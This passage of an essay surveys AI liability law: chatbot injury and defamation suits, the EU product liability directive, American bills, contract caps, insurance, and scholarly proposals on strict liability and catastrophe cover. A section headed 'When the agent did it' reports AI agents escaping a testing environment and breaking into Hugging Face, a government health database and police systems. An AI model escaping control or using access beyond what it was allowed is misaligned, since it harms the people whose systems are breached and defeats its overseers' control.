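Settling liability rules after deployment had a large cost for aircraft and implants, including lost sales, devices that were never developed, and the political fight. In aviation, the cost grew with the number of planes already sold, because manufacturers were liable for designs they could no longer change. Similarly, if a company deploys a technology widely before courts decide what it owes, a later rule may apply to all its past sales.

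But these cases probably overstate what an orderly change would cost, because courts and juries raised liability with little warning and in amounts that were hard to predict. A legislature could give companies time to adjust by announcing a rule several years ahead and applying it only to new products. I know of no study that measures such a change, perhaps because American legislatures have granted relief from liability more often than they have imposed it. Congress passed all three federal acts discussed here to protect companies.

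The earlier example assumed that a legislature could easily relax a mistaken rule and would discover the mistake within a year. But implant patents took four or five years to recover after Congress acted, and damage caps affected device patents mostly after five years. A legislature that reviewed its cap after two years would have seen almost no effect. Such delays make it harder to correct a rule that is too strict or too lenient.

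### Does anyone measure uncertainty itself?

None of these studies isolates the effect of legal uncertainty. Finkelstein points out that the vaccine fund reduced both the average cost of claims and its unpredictability, so the extra clinical trials could be a response to either. Galasso and Luo note the same problem with the implant suppliers, whose risk and uncertainty rose together.

DuPont's case also shows that a favourable rule may not protect a supplier from the expense of being sued. Courts had long held that a supplier of ordinary raw materials was not responsible for a finished product it had not designed. DuPont relied on that rule and won, but it still spent more than $40 million because the rule did not stop people from suing.

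The closest thing to a test came in 2008, when the Supreme Court decided *Riegel v. Medtronic*. A 1976 federal statute had left it unclear whether patients could bring state claims over medical devices that had passed the strictest federal review, and the Court held that they mostly could not. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices. But the ruling both clarified the law and reduced the makers' liability. To separate the two effects, economists would need a decision that made the outcome predictable without favouring either side.

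The timing of the device lawsuits is weaker evidence. The number of new products fell soon after a case began, stayed low however long the case lasted, and recovered only after it ended. Companies may have been waiting to learn what standard a court would apply, as one would expect when the law is unsettled. But lawyers also warn clients that redesigning a product during a case can look like an admission that the old one was defective, and that advice would cause the same delay even if the law were settled.

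## What is happening with AI now

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later no American statute or stable line of cases settles who pays when a chatbot contributes to an injury. In papers reproduced with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for families suing OpenAI cite company figures of more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the worldwide figure at 1.2 billion this September. By comparison, Americans took nearly half a century to register their first 27 million cars.

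### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of chatting with AI characters on the app Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit in the country against an AI company.

Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's claim, arguing partly that product liability covers tangible goods and a chatbot is software, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for those about the ideas its characters expressed. The Massachusetts court made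 much the same distinction for Instagram a year later.

Google had not sold the app, but Garcia accused it of contributing technology and computing infrastructure that the app needed to run, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component. DuPont won its implant cases because it had sold an ordinary raw material and taken no part in the design. An AI lab that only sells access to its model can make a similar argument, but one that helps a customer build the product probably can't.

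Conway refused to let the companies appeal early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. The best-known American ruling on chatbot injuries is therefore one trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case, which no other judge has to follow. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, still cites *Garcia* as confirmation that courts now focus more on what a design feature does and less on whether it is tangible.

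OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company makes this argument against three suits alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. In its filings in the California litigation, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Someone hurt by a service normally has to prove carelessness. Courts often judge product design claims by nearly the same test, but California, where most of the suits are, also lets a jury find a design defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

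### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, even words that allegedly led to a suicide. American courts had rejected claims over songs and films on similar grounds. Conway answered that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of program behind these chatbots. She left the question open for a later stage of the case, but the case settled first.

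Conway's doubt that chatbot text is protected speech may prove too narrow, because the Constitution also protects people's right to receive information. If chatbot text had no protection, a state could order chatbots to give only approved answers about an election. Conway accepted that Character.AI could raise its users' rights. But protecting readers from such orders does not require immunity for every design choice. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI says it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. One victim's widow replies that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its own conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

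Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for AI companies than it has been for platforms, because it covers only content that someone else provided. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. That seems right when a chatbot composes advice to a teenager, but it is less clear when a chatbot repeats a libel from a web page it has just searched, since another person wrote the original. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that social media companies have also been losing Section 230 arguments over design, even though their users write the posts.

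### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had cut him off from his family and acted as his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

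Causation will probably be the hardest issue in these cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died without ChatGPT, and it may have kept others alive. As with DES and breast cancer, a product can add to a common harm without anyone being able to identify the extra victims. Unlike the daughters of DES users, chatbot victims have a written record of what the product told the user, and courts can obtain it quickly. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to protect her from a former boyfriend who, she said, used ChatGPT to plan threats. Within days the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge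 Says*.

The damages cases have moved much more slowly. In November 2025 seven sets of plaintiffs asked the California courts to join the suits against OpenAI, because the defendant, the product and many of the legal questions were the same. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases and halted them until a new judge took over, which stopped the parties from arguing about whether the complaints were legally sound.

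The group of joined lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to 33 cases by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon. On 1 December, fifteen months after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Joining the cases avoids contradictory rulings and spares the families from repeatedly paying for the same experts. One settlement could also end all 33 cases before any court decides whether ChatGPT is a product.

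Other suits are outside the group. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case over two deaths, because a related state case would not resolve all of its claims. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly gave her for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine. They accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court accepted that comparison, it could judge the advice by what a competent doctor would have said, a much more demanding test than whether the software worked as designed.

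State governments are suing too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed separately against OpenAI on 14 October, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. To make these claims, a state need not prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Consumer law had the same advantage in New Mexico's case against Meta.

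### False statements about people

In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit. It answered that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host with no part in the case, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist found that this was false and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial.

The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* gave several independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes, and the person who read the false answer had not believed it, so nobody had reasonably taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since it had worked to reduce errors and told users about those that remained. He had also suffered no loss. The case illustrates Graham's warning about early cases, because most people harmed by a false accusation are harmed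 when others believe it.

The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot, falsely linked him to sexual assaults and to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss his suit. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her view that the case opens "a new frontier for defamation law", but she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. One of them is Starbuck's theory that Google built bias against him into the model, and his source for this is the chatbot itself. She declined to reject that theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. His earlier case against Meta ended in a settlement in 2025, so it did not resolve the legal questions.

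The law professor Eugene Volokh set out the case for protecting AI companies from claims that negligent design harmed someone's reputation in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. Even weak claims are expensive to defend, and a company that fears juries may stop its chatbot from saying anything about real people, even true things. Rich companies can insure themselves, but their small rivals can't. A legislature could therefore limit liability for negligent design to physical harm. Volokh finds the question difficult because other industries have made the same complaints and courts have usually allowed the claims anyway.

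Part of Volokh's argument is now out of date. He contrasted a reporter, who can check the facts of one story, with an AI company that might be unable to check each answer as carefully. Chatbots can now search the web and check a name before they answer, so a jury could reasonably ask why one had not done so.

### When the agent did it

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over this and similar incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to notice the escape, and that other agents broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia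 police. As the title suggests, the groups want a court order rather than damages. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

Two recent rules make it harder for a company to blame an AI system. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In August the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law that Dickinson used as a case study. A Techdirt article points out that the difficult part is identifying that person.

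Suppose a shop uses an agent that a software firm built on a laboratory's model, and the agent breaks into a rival shop's customer records. California's AB 316 bars all three from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The shop can still argue that it gave a harmless instruction, the software firm that the model misbehaved, and the laboratory that it could not have foreseen this use. The law does not set out how to divide the loss among them.

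Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July for a new legal structure, the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. A corporation's owners usually risk only what they put into it. If an AI-run firm with $10,000 in the bank did $1 million of damage, its victims would recover only $10,000, unless the law required insurance or allowed victims to sue whoever set up the firm.

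### Europe's new rule

The European Union planned two liability laws for AI but dropped one of them. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI's harmful output, and order the makers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

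The law that survived is the 2024 product liability directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, as a product, and so answers by statute the question that *Garcia* left open. The maker of a defective product must pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, whether or not it was careless. If the technical evidence makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely. No contract can limit what the company owes the victim.

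The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps the development-risk defence, and AI companies will surely use it when a model behaves in a way nobody predicted. Courts judge that defence by the most advanced accessible knowledge, and for frontier AI, the companies often hold that knowledge. The directive doesn't cover libel, discrimination or purely financial losses, so people with those claims lost the most when the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive.

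Models released before the starting date stay under the old rules. If two people in Lyon suffer the same injury in 2027, one from a model released in November 2026 and the other from one released in January 2027, only the second can use the new law. The first must either prove fault or rely on the 1985 directive, which leaves unclear whether software counts as a product. Lawyers will argue about when an update turns an old model into a new product. But AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas a light aircraft can fly for fifty years, so the old rules should soon cover few systems in general use.

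### American bills in both directions

American legislators have proposed both widening and narrowing AI companies' liability, but the enacted laws are modest. Besides AB 316, California adopted a law in 2025 that requires chatbot operators to have a protocol against suicidal content and lets people injured by a breach sue. The same year, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. If passed, it would settle whether AI systems count as products in favour of people like Megan Garcia.

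A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to protect developers of frontier models from liability for disasters, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The Price-Anderson Act also limited liability for the worst nuclear accidents, but it guaranteed victims a fund. The Illinois bill would have barred claims for ordinary carelessness in such disasters without creating a fund.

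The main dispute in Congress is over pre-emption of state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would, for three years, pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft exempts laws on the use or deployment of models. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the reported terms don't give victims a legal claim.

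The draft would probably leave negligence suits alone, because negligence law applies to every business and does not specifically regulate AI. It is more likely to affect AB 316, which names developers of AI, though barring a legal defense is different from regulating how a company trains a model. Critics feared the draft's provision would reach further than its wording. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would turn the present minimum of state protection into a federal maximum.

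Senate negotiators took a different approach in September. Their draft bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether an injured person could sue for a breach of the new duty, or whether "state AI laws" would include ordinary tort law.

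The wording of a federal AI statute could decide liability cases for decades. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules barred a claim over a missing airbag, even though Congress had tried to preserve tort suits. An AI company whose model had passed a federal review would have a similar argument unless the statute ruled it out.

Congress was still working from drafts in October, when a House Democrat released one that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In March, the White House had recommended nearly the opposite, that Congress stop states from penalising developers for crimes other people commit with their models. The Florida State plaintiffs are asking a court to impose that kind of liability.

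### Contracts and insurers

While the law is unsettled, companies set their own liability terms. OpenAI's consumer terms limit what it owes a user to $100 or the amount the user paid in the past year, whichever is more. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit relied on Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and on the limits in those terms. Such terms can't bind a stranger whom a user attacks. Whether they bind the user depends partly on whether ChatGPT counts as a product, because courts since *Vandermark* have refused to let sellers contract out of strict product liability.

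| If an American court treats ChatGPT's answers as | An injured user must usually prove | Effect of the $100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a product | A defect that caused the harm | None on a strict-liability claim |
| A service | Carelessness that caused the harm | Possibly valid, though courts often reject such limits for serious injuries |
| Protected speech | The user usually has no claim | None needed |

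Calling ChatGPT a service therefore makes the claim against OpenAI harder to prove and makes the contract more likely to cap the company's liability.

Insurers have begun to withdraw from covering AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered clauses for general business policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. In July, Claims Journal reported that insurers' interest in such exclusions was growing. Businesses can buy specialist policies for AI risks, but they have to know that they need them.

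Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a patient harmful advice and a court awards the patient $500,000. If the clinic's insurance policy excludes AI and the clinic can pay only $100,000, the patient won't receive the other $400,000, however much the law favors patients. Similarly, the Columbia researchers found that victims of uninsured American drivers in the 1930s usually collected nothing.

AI companies are much richer than a clinic, but they need insurance too. Press reports in late 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million. A single verdict like the $243 million one against Tesla in Miami would use up most of that. In 1976 the makers of swine flu vaccine won protection from Congress by refusing to supply it without insurance. AI companies have a weaker threat to make, because they depend on their product for income and are unlikely to stop selling it.

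### Is the early allocation hardening?

Contract terms and insurance exclusions are early obstacles to changing liability rules, since thousands of businesses now sign agreements based on the assumption that the developer will not pay. The industry has also organised politically through Leading the Future, a fund backed by investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who want stricter state regulation. Most of this political effort concerns regulation rather than tort law, though broad federal pre-emption of state law could affect both.

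Industry pressure has not yet produced a federal shield. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Olson's theory works best when everyone in a small group wants the same thing, but the AI companies are divided. The Illinois bill showed this, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an organization that supports AI safeguards.

Victims have been quicker to organise than in earlier industries. Injury claims surged a decade or two after railways and streetcars spread, whereas Garcia sued less than two years after ChatGPT's release. One reason is that her lawyers had already tried their theory on another industry, while the early victims Graham describes struggled because few lawyers would risk time on an untested claim. The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021 to sue platforms over teenagers' mental health, helped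 to bring Garcia's case and then seven of the first suits against OpenAI. The state attorneys general likewise turned to OpenAI within two months of settling with Meta.

Plaintiffs are filing suits quickly, but courts are not yet deciding them quickly. The defendants settled *Garcia*, the judge in the main California proceeding began by halting it, and the outcome in *Walters* depended on the fact that the reader did not believe what he read. For now, most losses stay with the people who suffer them, under rules that nobody has chosen. This benefits developers, but it has not yet become a rule that a legislature would have to repeal.

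## Proposals for ordering AI deployment and liability

Legal scholars disagree about how much of the liability law for AI to settle before models become more dangerous, though they rarely propose that companies stop releasing models until legislatures have decided who pays for accidents. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they are considering one user's death or an attack that kills thousands.

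### Release first and let courts adapt

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the best case for relying on the courts for now. American judges changed liability law for cars in *MacPherson* and later for mass-produced goods, and Sharkey expects them to do the same for AI. Regulators facing a new technology know too little to set good standards, and lawsuits can supply the missing information. A company that expects claims over hidden dangers has a reason to keep testing after release, and regulators can use what it finds.

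Drugs are already subject to both FDA review before sale and product liability afterward. Trials cannot include every kind of patient, and the Supreme Court has noted that the FDA has limited means to monitor 11,000 drugs. For AI, Sharkey treats product liability as an interim strategy and would eventually add a review before release. Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) develops this combination.

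Product liability can also reach a company several steps away from the injury. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that other firms added after the sale. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to add safeguards once it learns that users are retraining it on images of child abuse.

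Tort law's obvious weakness is that it is slow. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note that a claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. The chatbot cases have followed that pattern so far. Sharkey's own precedent was also slow to arrive, since the rule that *MacPherson* overturned had lasted 74 years.

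Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also doubts that lawsuits bring out information on balance. A company that studies its product's dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, and proof that it knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages. Suppose a developer can either sell access to a model through its own servers or post the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. The servers keep logs that could link a cyberattack to the model, but downloaded copies leave the developer with no such logs. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives the developer a reason to post the weights, which is the more dangerous option.

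Sharkey and Ramakrishnan are probably both right. Lawsuits inform the public by exposing what companies have written down, but they may also lead cautious companies to keep fewer records of their decisions. The Raines' lawyers, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch a model one day ahead of Google's.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that current product liability law can penalise safety measures, an effect the paper calls a perfection tax. Engineers usually write a safety measure as a goal, such as "filter harmful content", so every failure departs from what the maker intended and counts as a malfunction, however careful the design. If a filter blocks 9,999 dangerous answers out of 10,000, its maker could be strictly liable for the one it misses.

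Some writers would therefore choose the liability rule according to the harm. Abraham and Sharkey favour negligence for some uses of AI and product or strict liability for others, and consider whether insurance is available. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would make the company pay for physical harm regardless of fault when the company can prevent accidents most cheaply, consumers do not respond to the risk, and the remaining accidents are separate events that an insurer can cover. A chatbot's bad medical advice might meet all three conditions, but a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country would not meet the third.

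### Divide the risk by contract

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, expects courts to extend liability to AI much as Sharkey hopes, and thinks this could do great damage. American software companies have long disclaimed nearly all liability in terms of service that users must accept, and Ball credits this with much of the industry's growth. He doubts the arrangement can survive AI.

Under Ball's alternative, AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer would negotiate a contract for each use and price the risk. The developer might offer a florist millions of dollars of cover for routine automation and a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms and would probably need to require basic disclosures about each model. In return, developers who took part would receive a shield against tort claims.

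Contracts that allocate liability would at least be easy to revise, because a bad allocation lasts only until the parties renew. Customers would also know in advance what they could recover, whereas a lawsuit might bring them a large award or nothing.

The strongest objection, raised in a reader's comment under the essay, is that bystanders have not signed any contract. Suppose a cheaper way of running an AI agent saves the developer and its customer $5,000 a year but causes $20,000 of expected harm to strangers. If strangers cannot sue, the developer and customer both gain by choosing it. Ball acknowledges that contracts could include payments to third parties, but a liability shield would remove the main reason to offer them.

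Ball supports the proposal with a list of innovations that had legal shields, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. The list leaves out nuclear power, which declined despite its liability cap, and cars, which spread while their makers' liability grew. Ball accepts that contracts would not suit catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company's AI scientist accidentally started. For these he suggests shared insurance like the nuclear industry's.

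### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Weil, a law professor, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?* Someone hurt by flying rubble can collect damages even if the blaster took every precaution, because the law treats blasting as abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon and risky however careful people are. Weil would put the development of frontier AI in the same class. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause.

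The argument for strict liability rests on how little anyone understands AI systems. Under negligence, a victim normally has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the injury. If no existing test could have revealed what the model would do, there may be no such precaution. Under strict liability, the company that chose to deploy the model would still have to pay for the injury.

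Another reason to act early is that deployment would weaken the case for strict liability in court. Courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and therefore subject to strict liability, consider how common it is, and the American Law Institute's latest summary excludes activities in common use. In *Crosby*, Washington's supreme court refused strict liability for aircraft partly because flying was common. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers soon, which would make it harder for a court to call frontier AI uncommon. A legislature could still impose strict liability later.

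Ramakrishnan opposes a general strict-liability rule mainly because developers do not collect most of the benefit their models bring to other people. If a model taught programming and one student used the skill to steal from crypto wallets, the rule would make the developer pay for the theft. A developer liable for every misuse of information about medicine doses would make its model refuse to discuss doses, even with the many people who need to know.

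Weil argues that governments should subsidise the benefits instead of leaving victims to pay for them. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular answer. To do so, the subsidy would have to reward the right answers in the right circumstances, which no government could easily arrange.

A bill limited to catastrophes largely avoids the problem raised by the student thief example, but someone would still have to decide how to treat models that are both dangerous and useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal attack them. If criminals already have similar tools, releasing the model may do more good than harm, but strict liability would still discourage the release.

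Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil underrates negligence. Releasing a model despite a serious danger that nobody knows how to prevent can itself be careless. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Courts also relax the rules of proof when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain learned that a sailor had been missing for more than five hours and did not turn back to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the appeal court made the shipowner pay in full.

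Ramakrishnan would extend this leniency to AI. If a chatbot urged a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that fact alone. The proposal resembles the 1838 Steamboat Act, which treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Unlike the institute's bill, it would cover injuries far too small to count as catastrophes.

### Harms larger than the developer

Every rule that works by making a company pay is weaker when the harm could exceed the company's assets. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in harm, for an expected harm of $500 million. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent $500 million in expected harm.

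Some AI companies are worth far more than $50 billion, but this value consists largely of the profits that investors expect. A catastrophe could destroy it long before a court awarded damages, leaving the company less able to pay them.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability because a careful company may owe nothing. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm and must choose how much to spend on safety. The last column below applies only if a jury would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care.

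| Safety measures | Their cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
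| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer takes only the basic measures. Under negligence, it takes the advanced ones, as Ramakrishnan predicts. The comprehensive measures are best for society, but neither rule makes them worth buying for the developer. If the jury demanded them, the developer would return to the basic measures and risk losing everything, because that would cost it $60 million instead of $200 million. Negligence therefore helps only when careful conduct costs less than the company stands to lose.

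In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes solving this by letting people sue over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. In the first example, the developer could not pay for $450 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident first. If a court added $4.5 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by $450 million, which makes up the shortfall.

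This method is ingenious, but a jury would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, so a legislature would probably have to authorise awards on this basis. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

A large claim can lead a company to take more risks. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose before the court rules, so it may rush out a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that direct regulation might be premature, but has since concluded that frontier AI urgently needs it because liability cannot deal with harms of this size.

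### Insurance as a condition of release

A legislature could require developers to insure against catastrophes before they release a model, as it requires drivers to have insurance before they drive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers make their customers safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

Insurance normally weakens the incentive to be careful, since someone else will pay. It improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this loss of care. An insurer can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse cover, promote safer methods, or pay for research. But insurers also underprice risk to win business, accept superficial compliance, and sometimes encourage customers to hide information.

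Suppose the law requires the developer worth $50 billion to carry $200 billion of insurance and caps its liability at that amount, so the insurer pays everything the developer owes. The insurer expects to pay out $200 million, so it must charge a premium of at least that much. A precaution costing $60 million would halve the risk.

| Situation | What the developer saves by halving the risk | Does it buy the precaution? |
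|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $25 million | No |
| Premium falls with the risk | $100 million | Yes |
| Premium stays the same | Nothing | No |

Insurance with a fixed premium is worse than no insurance, because it removes the developer's reason to spend even $20 million on a precaution that it would have paid for if uninsured.

Trout finds that insurers have little to add for small risks and ordinary product accidents, where careless companies already lose customers. They can help most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties. Several features of frontier AI leave room for insurers to help. Companies race for market share, their founders tend towards overconfidence, and one firm's safety research benefits rivals that did not pay for it. An accident like Three Mile Island would also damage the reputations of careful and careless developers alike.

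Insurers are unlikely to fill this gap without a mandate, and a badly designed one could make matters worse. Trout opposes a broad requirement that many insurers could satisfy with shallow policies. A better mandate would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A mutual's members would have reason to inspect one another, because each would help pay for the others' disasters.

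Trout's plan works best if the law also channels claims to one party, as Price-Anderson does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from nuclear power. Nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets outsiders do harm, and the paper argues that AI developers should likewise answer for misuse of their systems. But unlike a nuclear operator, which controls its site, an AI developer often loses control of its model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that receives a copy of a model and carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases. Channelling would make the developer pay for the university's mistake and discourage the developer from sharing the model.

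The greatest difficulty is finding enough cover. After nearly seventy years, American reactor owners and their insurers together provide about $16 billion, far short of the $200 billion in the example. The Future of Life Institute describes possible AI failures as too large for any insurer to absorb. A mandate could still make developers responsible for the first layer of losses, but the government would have to promise money for larger losses or leave victims uncompensated.

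If insurance were compulsory, an insurer could also block a release by refusing cover. This would be close to licensing, except that a private company would make the decision. Whether that is an advantage depends on who would otherwise decide. If no regulator checks models before release, an insurer with its own money at risk may be a reasonable substitute.

### Shields in return for safety work

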